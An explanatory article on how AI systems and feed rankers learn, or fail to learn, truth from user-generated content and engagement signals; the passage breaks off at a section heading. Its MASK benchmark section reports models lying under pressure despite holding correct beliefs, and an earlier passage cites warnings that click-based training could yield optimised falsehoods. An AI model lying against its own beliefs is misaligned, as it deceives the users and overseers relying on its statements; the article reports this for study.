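# Learning truth from user-generated content and engagement signals

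## User-generated content, engagement signals and what it means for a model to be truthful

User-generated content is text, images or video that ordinary users post on forums, social networks and review sites without an editor checking it first. Engagement signals are the sites' records of how people react to that content, such as who clicked, liked, replied or shared, and how long they kept watching. Developers of AI systems rely heavily on both kinds of data because they are cheap and abundant. Neither comes with labels showing which claims are true, so a system that learns from them has to learn the difference indirectly, if it learns it at all.

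### Three kinds of system

User-generated content reaches language models, which generate the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT, mostly through training on web pages that include forum threads, product reviews and comment sections. Developers can later train a model further on users' reactions to its answers, such as a thumbs-up or a choice of the better of two answers. A reaction that states or implies that a user liked an answer is an approval signal.

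A content classifier takes a post and outputs a category or a score, such as the probability that the post is misinformation. It is trained on labelled posts. Professional fact-checkers work slowly and can label few posts, so developers often use substitutes for their labels, such as users' complaints about a post or the reputation of the website it links to. Some classifiers also take reactions to a post as input, on the assumption that false posts spread or draw replies in a recognisable way. Once a classifier is in use, new complaints and appeals from users can become labels for its next version.

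Ranking systems, which order posts in a feed or a page of results, use engagement signals as training labels. The site logs whether the viewer reacted each time it displayed a post, and the system learns from these logs to predict reactions to new posts. Engagement-based ranking then scores each post with a formula that weights the different kinds of predicted reaction, and puts the highest-scoring posts on top. People can react only to posts they see, so the current ranking affects the data used for later training.

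### Pretraining, post-training and reward models

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a language model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, it takes weeks or months and exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples. For text, the task is to predict what comes next. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper on OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, treat the probability of a text as a product of conditional probabilities:

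p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Each s is a token, which is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the model's internal weights to give a higher probability to the tokens that came next in the text. Nobody has to label the data, because the right answers are the same text shifted by one token, as explained on *GPT-2*, Hugging Face's public download page for the model. The task is hard for people. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* describes a game in which 60 players made 18,530 guesses about random web documents and got 29% right, well below what large models manage. The formula has no term for truth, so if web pages often say that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, "luck" is the correct prediction after "seven years of bad". *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) uses this superstition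 to illustrate what GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, would repeat. This is an imitative falsehood, a false answer that a model gives because people often write it.

Post-training teaches the pretrained model to answer questions and follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning does this by continuing the training on a smaller, more specific set of texts. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, receives a score, and shifts towards answers that score well, so the source of the score matters a great deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the score follows people's preferences, from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers use for tasks such as mathematics and code, where correctness is part of the task. Developers also gather user feedback after release and often continue fine-tuning, so approval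 signals can keep arriving for as long as a product is in use.

A reward model supplies the score when a person cannot read every answer. Raters see two answers to the same question and choose one. From many such choices the developer trains a second model, which gives each answer a number r, usually on the assumption that

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

An answer that scores one point higher than its rival should then win about 73% of the comparisons. Developers train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Accuracy raises the score only to the extent that raters notice and prefer it. A developer can change this by asking raters a different question, such as whether an answer is true. Evans and colleagues list reinforcement learning on people's judgements of truth as a remedy, and they include reinforcement learning on clicks among the techniques that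 may lead to untruthful systems.

### A quality filter made of votes

GPT-2 is a useful case because OpenAI published its rule for choosing the training text. It wanted a large and varied collection of web pages. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, was the obvious source, but Radford and colleagues found, as earlier users had, that many of its documents were mostly unintelligible. Paying people to sort the pages would have cost far too much. So OpenAI collected pages that users had linked to on Reddit, a network of discussion forums, and kept a page only if the link had received at least 3 karma. Karma is a running score of users' votes for and against a post.

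The filter left 45 million links. After removing duplicates and some further cleaning, OpenAI had slightly more than 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text, which it called WebText. It also removed every Wikipedia page, because other datasets draw on Wikipedia and the overlap would have made the model's test results harder to interpret. Reddit users selected the pages in WebText but did not write most of them.

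Radford and colleagues at OpenAI call the vote threshold a rough indicator of whether other users found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny". A footnote in OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post that announced GPT-2, gives much the same reason and adds that the filter produced higher-quality data than datasets such as Common Crawl. *WebText Background*, the documentation for OpenWebText2, a public successor to the corpus, describes Reddit as "decentralized curation by design".

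Even a low threshold should exclude much of the worst material, because hardly anyone votes for a page of machine-made gibberish. But "quality" here means only that a page is readable and that a few people liked it. Voters could score a link without opening the page, let alone checking its claims, so a hoax that amused people passed as easily as a careful news article. The selected pages may have been somewhat more accurate if Reddit's users tended to link to reputable sites, but the threshold did not test for accuracy.

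OpenAI's model card for GPT-2, quoted by Hugging Face, warns that such models "do not distinguish fact from fiction" and says OpenAI does not support uses that require the text to be true. A model trained on unfiltered pages would have needed the same warning, so it doesn't show whether the karma filter helped or hurt. Outsiders know much less about the training data of newer models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes elaborate filtering to remove harmful content and duplicates and to balance topics, but it also notes that transparency about training data is limited and inconsistent.

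### Truthful, honest, calibrated

"Truthful" and "honest" mean nearly the same thing in ordinary speech, but research on language models needs to distinguish them. Evans and colleagues define a truthful system as one that states S only if S is true, and an honest system as one that states S only if it believes S. In their example, an object in the sky is a plane. If a system says "It's a plane", its statement is truthful, whatever the system represents internally. If a system internally takes the object for a bird and says "It's a bird", its statement is honest but false.

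The difference between honesty and truthfulness matters for anything that learns from user-generated content, because a model can absorb a popular error during pretraining and then repeat it honestly. In its constitution for the Claude models, Anthropic says that Claude should not tell even white lies. This strict standard of honesty would not, on its own, rule out a mistake that the model had sincerely learned.

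Measuring a model's honesty requires some way to find out what it believes, and it is not obvious that models believe anything. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) use a working definition of belief as the answer a model gives consistently when it is not under pressure to lie. They first put the model in a situation that rewards a falsehood, then ask it about the same fact three times without pressure and compare the answers. One of their test facts is that the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%. A model is lying if it gives this figure when asked neutrally but writes under pressure that the rate was below 5%. If it believed the lower figure, it would count as honest but inaccurate.

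Among 30 widely used models of the time, none was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, although highly capable ones tended to hold correct beliefs in over 70%. In this benchmark, "accuracy" refers to whether a model's beliefs are correct, while "truthful" refers to whether its statements are. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). The prompts were designed to provoke lies, so these figures do not measure how often models lie in ordinary use, and the models date from early 2025 or before. The results do show that a model can hold accurate beliefs and still be dishonest, and that a good score for factual knowledge is poor evidence of honesty.

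A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is correct. If it gives 70% confidence for each of a hundred claims and 70 are correct, it is calibrated. A model that expresses certainty about the same hundred claims makes the same number of errors but is badly calibrated. Evans and colleagues include calibration in a broad sense of truthfulness, along with not misleading people with true statements, but use "truthfulness" alone for the narrower aim of avoiding falsehoods.

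They prefer this narrower aim, truthfulness, to honesty as a standard for two reasons. First, evaluators can check a model's statements against the world without looking inside the model. Second, a rule that enforces only honesty has a loophole. If training rewards a false statement and penalises any gap between what the model says and what it believes, the model can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood. Truthfulness has a loophole too, because a model can avoid false statements by asserting nothing. A test therefore has to count refusals as well as errors.

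### What counts as true in the studies

Evans and colleagues use a minimal account of truth, on which "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and nothing here requires a fuller theory. The practical difficulty is deciding which of thousands of items are true. Researchers have mostly relied on three substitutes for that decision.

Verified answers provide the cleanest measure of truthfulness. The researcher picks questions with a settled answer, as in the poverty-rate example, and compares the model's answers with it. This method leaves out anything people seriously dispute, and Ren and colleagues deliberately excluded subjective and widely debated matters. Scoring free text also introduces some error, even when the right answer is known. Their automated pipeline agreed with their hand-assigned labels in 86.4% of 150 examples.

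Fact-checking organisations investigate claims that actually circulate and publish rulings such as "false" or "mostly true". The weak point is selection, because fact-checkers choose claims that are prominent and suspicious. Their archives are therefore not a random sample of what people post, and a system that does well on them may do worse on everyday content. Graded rulings also have to be converted to yes or no before most classifiers can train on them.

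Ratings of news sources scale best. Experts, or sometimes panels of ordinary readers, rate a few hundred or a few thousand websites for reliability, and every post that links to a site gets the site's rating. Much of the research on social networks depends on this method because researchers can't check millions of posts one by one. But source quality is only a stand-in for the truth of a claim, since unreliable sites also publish accurate information, such as football scores, and good newspapers sometimes make errors that they later correct.

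A made-up example illustrates the size of the problem. Half of 1,000 claims come from reliable sites, where 95% of claims are true, and half come from unreliable sites, where 60% are true. A classifier that has learned only to recognise the site will call every claim in the first half true and every claim in the second half false. It scores 100% against the source ratings, but it is right about only 475 claims in the first half and 200 in the second, or 67.5% overall. A study that reports only the 100% score has measured how well the classifier recognises sites.

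### Two claims to test

Many people believe that models inherit the quality of their data. This may mean only that more false claims in the training text lead to more false answers. There are already reasons to doubt the stricter reading, that a model trained on text in which a tenth of the claims are false will be wrong about a tenth of the time. OpenAI reported that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, which it is unlikely to have learned from many web pages, so some errors have another origin. Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rises with computing power, which suggests that the data alone do not determine the result, although larger models usually differ in their data and post-training too. Researchers cannot isolate the effect of the data without knowing what the data contain, and for commercial models they mostly do not know.

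The other claim is that engagement does not track truth. It could mean that reactions bear no relation to accuracy, that false posts draw more of them, or that accurate posts have a slight advantage too weak to rely on. These possibilities call for different remedies. The answer may also depend on how heavily a system relies on the signal. To meet a minimum of three karma, a page needs to be little more than readable and not dull, and such a filter can help somewhat even if votes and accuracy are barely related. But training a system to get as many clicks as possible favours whatever draws clicks, whether or not it is true. Evans and colleagues warned in 2021 that reinforcement learning on clicks could produce optimised falsehoods, perhaps without the developers knowing. That was a prediction about future systems, and it needs separate evidence.

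## Theory: what a model can infer about truth from text alone

Pretraining scores a model only on how well it predicts text. The penalty, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to whatever came next. Suppose 100 comparable documents raise the same question, and 70 of them give a false answer while 30 give the true one. If the model gives the false answer probability q, its average loss on these documents is

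L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The minimum is at q = 0.7, where the loss is 0.61. A model that put 99% on the true answer would have a loss of 3.23, and further training would move it away from the truth. Extra capacity lets a model fit the frequencies in the text more closely, which brings q nearer to 0.7. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes the ideal pretrained model as one whose probabilities exactly match those of the training text, although training such a model would take a prohibitive amount of data.

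Even on this simple account, the share of errors in the output need not equal the share in the data. If 70 of 100 documents are false, the model answers wrongly 70% of the time when the developer draws answers at random in proportion to their probability. If the system always gives its most probable answer, it repeats the falsehood every time, but it would never do so if only 30 of the documents were false.

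Early evidence fitted the frequency argument. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The largest models they tested were generally the least truthful, which they would expect if models learn false answers from their training text. But *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) cites later work in which truthfulness rose again beyond a certain model size, so something besides raw frequency must affect the answers.

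### Two worlds with the same text

A model could do better than repeat the majority if the corpus contained some other sign of which answer is true. The identification argument shows the limit of this. If people in two possible worlds wrote exactly the same text but the facts differed, a training procedure that had only the text would produce the same model in both, and that model could not be right in both where the facts differ. More text wouldn't help, because it would also be the same in both worlds, so only an added assumption could rule one of them out.

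Even when everybody is honest and reasons perfectly, you can't always determine the correct answer from their votes and confidence. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, 2017) constructed two questions on which ideal respondents give identical votes with identical confidence, although the correct answers are opposite. Each respondent starts from the same background odds, receives one private clue, votes accordingly and calculates their confidence using Bayes' rule.

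| | Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared odds of "yes" to "no" before any clue | 7 to 5 | 1 to 2 |
| Share voting "yes" if the answer is yes | 20/21 | 2/3 |
| Share voting "yes" if the answer is no | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Correct answer | No (it is Harrisburg) | Yes |
| Actual share voting "yes" | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of "yes" voters | 2/3 | 2/3 |
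| Confidence of "no" voters | 5/6 | 5/6 |

An observer who sees only the last three rows cannot tell the two cases apart, however many people vote. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* calls this an "identification problem", a term from econometrics. Prelec and colleagues avoid it by also asking each respondent to predict how others will vote, then choosing the answer that is more popular than predicted. Across 490 questions, this method made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority. Ordinary text contains a little of this information, in phrases such as "contrary to popular belief", but a corpus does not include predictions of what others believe about every claim.

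Cleaning the corpus would not remove the difficulty either. In *No Free Lunch*, Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024) prove that a learner can fail even when all its training text is true and it has only two candidate models to choose between. Each candidate writes statements from one of two large classes. In one possible world, everything in the first class is true, but only a scattered selection from the second is. In the other, the classes are reversed. Half of the training text comes from each class, and a sample of realistic size contains almost no repeats, so the learner cannot tell which class is entirely true. For any learning rule, there is a case in which the learner picks the wrong candidate more than a third of the time, and that candidate writes almost only false statements. A program that only repeated its training text would avoid this, but it could never write anything new. To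 do better, Wu and colleagues have to assume that the set of true statements is not too complicated.

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) finds that checking a model's output faces much the same obstacle as writing. The paper's detector receives an endless stream of true statements and must eventually settle on whether everything a language model can output is true. The paper proves that a detector can do this only if it could also work out from the stream which of the candidate worlds, or possible sets of true statements, it is in. That is impossible for most collections of worlds. For example, take a numbered list of statements. In one world all of them are true, and in each of the others only the first n are, for some n. However many true statements the detector has seen, it cannot tell whether it has reached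 the end of the true ones.

These worst-case theorems show that no method works in every conceivable world, but a method that fails in some contrived world may still do well in ours.

### When agreement is evidence

Text becomes evidence about the facts once we assume something about how people write it. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, assumes that sources make their errors independently and are right more often than not. If three independent sources answer a question with two possible answers, and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right when all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), for a total of 78.4%. With 101 such sources, the majority is almost never wrong. But if each source is right only 40% of the time, the majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and the majority of 101 only about 2%. Adding people therefore makes the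 majority more accurate on questions that most people get right, and less accurate on popular misconceptions.

Correlated errors weaken the evidence even when the sources are good. If the three sources all copy one report, their majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single source. The larger danger is overconfidence, because someone who starts with even odds should be about 93% sure when three independent sources agree, but only 70% sure when the three are copies. Milder correlation also matters when there are many sources. If every pair has a correlation of 0.2, the average of a hundred sources is about as noisy as the average of five independent ones.

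Copying is common even in professional news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found near-copies at other outlets for 18.9% of 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019. This is probably an underestimate, because their sample held only about 28% of the full collection and so lacked many of the matching articles. Most of the copying came from news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. Developers routinely remove duplicates from training text, but that catches only the most obvious copies. The detector in this study found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 200 articles that a language model had reworded.

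Metales and colleagues also tested whether language models give less weight to copies. They showed models short reports about invented people, so that the models had no other knowledge of them. Llama 3.2, a small open model, accepted 6% of the false claims after one report and 71% after three identical copies from different outlets. For phi4, a larger model, acceptance rose from 21% to 90%. Adding a note that the copies were reprints of a single agency story made no significant difference to either model, but Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims once it had the note. All the models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, as we would expect from the identification argument. Because the reports were in the prompt, the experiment doesn't measure how copies affect pretraining.

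People can also make the same mistake without copying each other, because they share the same background knowledge. Prelec and colleagues asked art professionals to estimate the prices of twentieth-century works. Most of them knew that expensive works are rare and guessed low when unsure. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of putting it on the correct side of $30,000. The majority of the panel was right only 10% of the time, because the vote counted the same general knowledge once for every person.

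### Estimating who is reliable

A simple majority vote gives every source the same weight. It would be better to give accurate sources more weight, but measuring accuracy seems to require knowing the answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the sources' accuracy and the answers together. They applied the method to medical records, where several doctors question the same patient and nobody knows the true response. One common way to run the method starts with the majority vote as a provisional answer to each question. It then estimates each rater's error rates against those answers, uses the rates to reweight the votes, and repeats these two steps until the results settle.

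Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through a case in which the model overrules the majority. Here it is with "true" and "false" as the two categories, when 20% of all claims are true:

| Rater | Answers "true" when the claim is true | Answers "true" when the claim is false | Vote on this claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% | True |
| B | 65% | 30% | True |
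| C | 90% | 20% | False |

Multiplying the share of true claims by the probability of these votes for a true claim gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. The same calculation for false claims gives 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. The claim therefore has an 11% chance of being true, although two of the three raters voted for it. The low share of true claims is part of the reason, but even if true and false claims were equally common, the chance would be only 34%, because C, the best rater, voted against it.

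Under this method, votes alone cannot establish whether the larger camp of raters is accurate or consistently mistaken, because both accounts fit the data equally well. If we swap the labels "true" and "false" on every claim and reverse each rater's error rates to match, so that someone who was right 90% of the time is now wrong 90% of the time, the probability of every observed vote stays the same. Analysts usually break this symmetry by assuming that most raters do better than chance, which favors the first account. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that if too many raters are adversarial, the model "cannot separate the truth from the lies". The same problem can arise without malice. On a forum where most users share a misconception, the method would rate them as accurate and treat the informed minority as poor raters.

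The model also assumes that raters' answers are independent of each other once the true label is fixed. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, a later analysis, identifies this as the model's key assumption. Passonneau and Carpenter describe a project in which annotators overlooked the same hard-to-spot names, so their agreement made them look more accurate than they were. If raters split along political lines, the hidden category that best explains their votes may be which side a claim suits rather than whether it is true.

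A few verified answers can help a model tell which camp is more accurate. If the larger camp is right on nine of ten checked claims, the account in which it is usually wrong fits badly. Karbasi and colleagues prove a more general result: if their detector also receives false statements correctly labelled as false, detection is possible in principle for every countable collection of worlds. They take this as support for training on human feedback, but the theorem requires correct labels, and a rater's preference for one answer over another does not label either as true or false. Some text contains its own checks, such as a computer program printed with its output or a forecast followed by the result. These checks help most with mathematics, code and sport. They help less with the health claims or rumours that people argue about online, and a person's accuracy about football may not carry over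 to vaccines.

### What varied text adds

Real documents contain much more than the question and count of answers the model has seen so far, and a model can predict them better if it learns who is likely to write what. Suppose that 70 of the 100 documents in the first example are forum posts, 66 of them false, and the other 30 are reference pages, 4 of them false. A model that can tell the two apart will assign the falsehood a probability of 94% on the forum and 13% on a reference page, which reduces its average loss from 0.61 to 0.27. Learning how the world works also improves prediction. For example, a model that can do arithmetic will predict correct sums it has never seen.

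Joshi and colleagues build their "persona hypothesis" on this idea. They suggest that truthful writers resemble each other in style and beliefs, so a model can group them together and predict that they will be truthful on new topics. To test this, they trained small models on equations from invented authors. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, for example addition and subtraction, and each author tended to use one or the other. When some authors were truthful on every operator, the models learned to predict true answers for a new truthful author, even on an operator that author had never used. When each author was truthful on a different set of operators, there was no such group to learn from, and the models tended to give false answers for the most truthful new author, because the most similar author in training used the false meaning of the operator being tested.

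Joshi and colleagues also fine-tuned Alpaca, an existing language model, on true answers to some of the TruthfulQA questions. On unrelated questions from the same test, the share of truthful answers rose from 32% to 58% by human judgement. This is hard to explain if the model had merely stored the most frequent answer to each question. Some of the gain may be superficial, though, because many of the questions rest on a false premise, so "no" is often correct. They acknowledge that their invented authors were labelled by name, whereas a real model has to infer the author from the text.

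Natural text also offers some support for the counter-argument. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports that false statements in news cluster in the same articles, which makes it useful for a model to track an article's reliability. The counter-argument therefore refutes the view that a language model can learn only how often people repeat a claim.

The identification argument still holds, because separating true from false using text alone requires an added assumption, that truthful sources have something in common which false ones lack. This is plausible when errors are scattered, since there are many ways to be wrong and they rarely agree. It is much less plausible for a coherent falsehood, a set of false claims that follow one consistent rule. A community with its own experts, terminology and mutually supporting claims can look as orderly as a science.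 *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) examines coherent falsehoods directly in experiments on contradictory corpora. Pretraining can also teach a model to separate true from false without training it to favor the true answer, because a model that has correctly identified an unreliable forum still lowers its loss by continuing the thread with the falsehood.

### Errors from perfect text

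Bad data cannot be the only cause of false answers, because Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining produces errors even when every statement in the corpus is true. Their proof compares writing with a simpler task, in which a classifier has to say whether a statement is valid. Half of the test statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are random plausible errors. Any language model can serve as the classifier if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that sorts these statements badly must also write many invalid ones:

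error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| is the number of plausible errors. For someone's birthday, one date is right and 364 are wrong, so this ratio is tiny. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their share of the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large gap could lower its loss just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

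Birthdays show where the errors come from. They follow no pattern, so a model can learn a person's birthday only by seeing it. Many people's birthdays appear in a single document, perhaps an obituary, and the share of facts that appear exactly once is a good estimate of how much is missing from the corpus. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. The model has learned that texts state such dates, so it produces one. When they asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

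A model can also be too limited for its task. The language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model cannot predict whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, because its only input is "out of", which would be the same if the sentence were about a man. If the two cases are equally common, the model will be wrong at least half the time, however good its data.

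The bound also has limits. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper that the new proof extends, finds no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors on facts that appear more than once, or on systematic facts such as arithmetic. Errors are also not inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never state a falsehood. Such a program would be a poorly calibrated model of text, so pretraining does not produce one. Post-training can move a model toward this behavior if the grading gives credit for abstaining.

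Kalai and colleagues treat errors copied from the corpus as a separate cause, under the old label "garbage in, garbage out", and do not analyze them formally. Removing false pages should reduce errors that come from popular misconceptions repeated across the corpus, but it does not help with a birthday that appears once or not at all. A strict filter could even make errors about rare facts slightly more common, by leaving only one mention of some facts that previously had several.

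## Theory: what engagement and approval can reveal about truth

A model can compare the claims in a text with claims made elsewhere. A log of reactions shows only that people clicked, replied or pressed a thumbs-up button, which they also do for reasons other than thinking a post is true. How much a system can learn about truth from such a log depends on how much accuracy affects people's reactions. How much using the log helps or harms also depends on how strongly the system then selects for those reactions.

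### From reactions to a ranking score

The score used in engagement-based ranking is usually a weighted sum. The system multiplies the predicted probability of each reaction by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(click) + …

The social network X, formerly Twitter, publishes much of the code behind its "For You" feed. The notes to its May release (X, 2026) list 15 reactions that its model predicts from the viewer's past behavior. Liking, reposting and sharing raise a post's score, while blocking or muting the author and reporting the post lower it. None of the 15 is a judgment of the post's accuracy. Reporting a post comes closest, but people also report posts for spam or abuse.

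X added the working weights on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports that copying a post's link counted 40 times as much as liking it. The most recent values come from Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread written after 24 November 2026 by one user who reads each release with the help of a language model, so they may contain mistakes. Here they are applied to two imaginary posts with made-up probabilities:

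| Predicted reaction | Weight | Exciting rumor | Dull correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.708 | 10% → +0.071 | 4% → +0.028 |
| Click | 0.274 | 20% → +0.055 | 10% → +0.027 |
| "Not interested" | −55.72 | 0.1% → −0.056 | 0.05% → −0.028 |
| Score | | 0.070 | 0.028 |

The rumor scores much higher than the correction. But if its chance of a "not interested" rose from 0.1% to 0.2%, its score would drop to 0.014 and the correction would rank higher. Negative reactions can therefore have a large effect on the score. However, a viewer may tap "not interested" on a correction because it is boring or unwelcome, which lowers the score of a true post.

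Because the score is a sum, plenty of one reaction can make up for a lack of another. At the weights Twitter published in 2023, 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like, 27 extra percentage points of predicted likes were worth one point of predicted replies. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, call this "engagement fungibility". They argue that it helps posts linking to unreliable sites, because those posts get more of their engagement from one-click reactions. X cut the reply weight to 5.0 in August 2026, but changing the weights still lets one reaction make up for another. Li and Gao would instead hold a post back until the system predicts enough replies and quotes, and in their simulation this narrowed the gap in exposure between unreliable and reliable sources. Their argument depends on replies being more thoughtful than likes, which is plausible on average.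 But people also reply to insult an author or to point out that a claim is false, and the formula gives all these replies the same weight.

Outsiders can examine the formula more easily than the system around it. X withheld the parts that use its Grok language model to predict whether a post breaks the rules, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced an older release from 2025 and found that it lacked 13 models, services, lists and settings that the running code needed. It also points out that outsiders cannot confirm whether a company runs the code it publishes. Platforms also change their weights often, so any table of them is soon out of date, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm what does it tell us* noted of the 2023 release.

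### Weak evidence and strong selection

The claim that engagement carries little information about truth is easy to confuse with the claim that ranking by engagement promotes falsehoods. Both can be true, and they have different consequences.

To illustrate how little popularity can reveal about truth, suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 posts are false, and that 10.7% of the false posts and 10% of the true ones become popular. That gives 107 popular false posts and 900 popular true ones. Learning that a post is popular therefore raises the probability that it is false only from 10% to 107/1,007, or 10.6%. By Bayes' rule, raising that probability above 50% would take 33 independent signals of the same strength, all pointing the same way. Likes, shares and replies are far from independent, because each of them puts the post in front of more people.

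For an illustration of selection, suppose again that 10% of posts are false. Engagement follows a normal distribution among true posts and the same distribution among false ones, shifted up by half a standard deviation. Engagement is still a poor guide to any single post, since a random false post beats a random true one only 64% of the time. But a feed shows people mostly the posts at the top:

| Posts shown | Share that are false |
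|---|---|
| All | 10% |
| Top tenth by engagement | 20% |
| Top hundredth | 28% |
| Top thousandth | 36% |

The share climbs because the ratio of the false-post curve to the true-post curve grows with engagement. A false post is e^(0.5z − 0.125) times as likely as a true post to have an engagement level z standard deviations above the average for true posts. This ratio is about 1.5 at z = 1 and 4 at z = 3.

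These numbers, like the earlier ones, are invented, and they depend on two assumptions: the size of the shift and the shape of the curve. The gap between 10% and 10.7% corresponds to a shift of only about 0.04 standard deviations. Selection magnifies such a small shift only slightly, so about 11% of the top hundredth would be false. As for the curve, suppose engagement instead follows a power law in which doubling the cut-off halves the number of posts above it. If false posts draw 1.5 times as much engagement as true ones, they make up 14% of the posts above any high cut-off.

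Selection also magnifies differences in the other direction. If false posts drew half a standard deviation less engagement, they would make up only 4% of the top tenth and under 3% of the top hundredth. Whether engagement-based ranking spreads falsehood therefore depends on the direction of the gap as well as its size, and a platform can learn these only by measuring real posts.

### Goodhart's law

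Engagement is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimizes in place of the one its designers want. The general warning about proxies is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. People now usually state the law more bluntly, as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

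Suppose accurate posts tend to get slightly more engagement, so that accuracy and engagement follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.1. The top 1% of posts by engagement will average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean in engagement but only 0.27 above it in accuracy. Ranking by engagement therefore selects slightly for accuracy but mostly for other qualities, such as novelty, humor or outrage.

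The rest comes from people changing their behavior. Once a reply counts as much as many likes, authors learn to ask for replies, and a high reply count stops being a sign that a post gave people something to discuss. Mick reports that X now labels posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks, and that, according to X's own description of the reply label, predicted replies no longer count towards the score of a post that carries it. He could not confirm that X had switched this on, because one setting is missing from the public code. Such a rule may restore some of the signal's value for a while, but authors will adapt to it too.

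The amount of pressure a selection method puts on users matters here. GPT-2's karma filter put hardly any on Reddit's users, because they were not posting to get links into a training set. But a feed that determines who gets an audience puts a great deal of pressure on everyone who wants one.

### When impulses and considered preferences differ

Reactions can mislead a platform even if no author is trying to game them, because people often do things online that they would not endorse on reflection. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2024) models a platform that wants to benefit its users but can observe only what they do. Each user has both considered preferences and impulses. Users decide whether to open the app based on their considered preferences, and if they kept following those, they would close it once the content was no longer worth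 their time. But when the next item is tempting enough, they can act on impulse and keep scrolling.

In a simplified version with made-up numbers, each visit starts with ten posts worth 3 units each to the user, and later posts are worth nothing. Every post takes time that would be worth 1 unit to the user elsewhere. After the tenth post, the user wants to stop but gives in to each further post with a fixed probability.

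| Chance of giving in to the next post | Expected posts per visit | Value of the visit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 | +19 |
| 90% | 19 | +11 |
| 95% | 29 | +1 |
| 96% | 34 | −4 |

A platform that judges changes by the length of visits would see an improvement at every step up to 95%, even though the user loses value at each one. At 96%, a user who understands their own habits stops opening the app, and engagement falls to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues derive this pattern in their fuller model, and it resembles the experience of deleting an app after using it for hours a day.

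More engagement is sometimes good for users. If the platform had instead found twenty worthwhile posts, visits would also have lengthened, and the user would have been better off. A log of visit lengths looks the same in both cases, much as identical text can come from two worlds with different facts. Which case applies depends on the kinds of content the platform can choose from, so the company needs information beyond behavior, such as what users say they value.

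Kleinberg and colleagues model what benefits the user, which is not the same as truth. Applying their model to false posts requires assuming that people's considered preferences favor accuracy more than their impulses do. Li and Gao make a similar assumption when they treat likes as fast reactions and replies as slow ones. The assumption seems reasonable for someone looking up a drug's side effects, but it is less obvious for a committed partisan, who may prefer stories that flatter their own side even after reflection.

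### When some users react more than others

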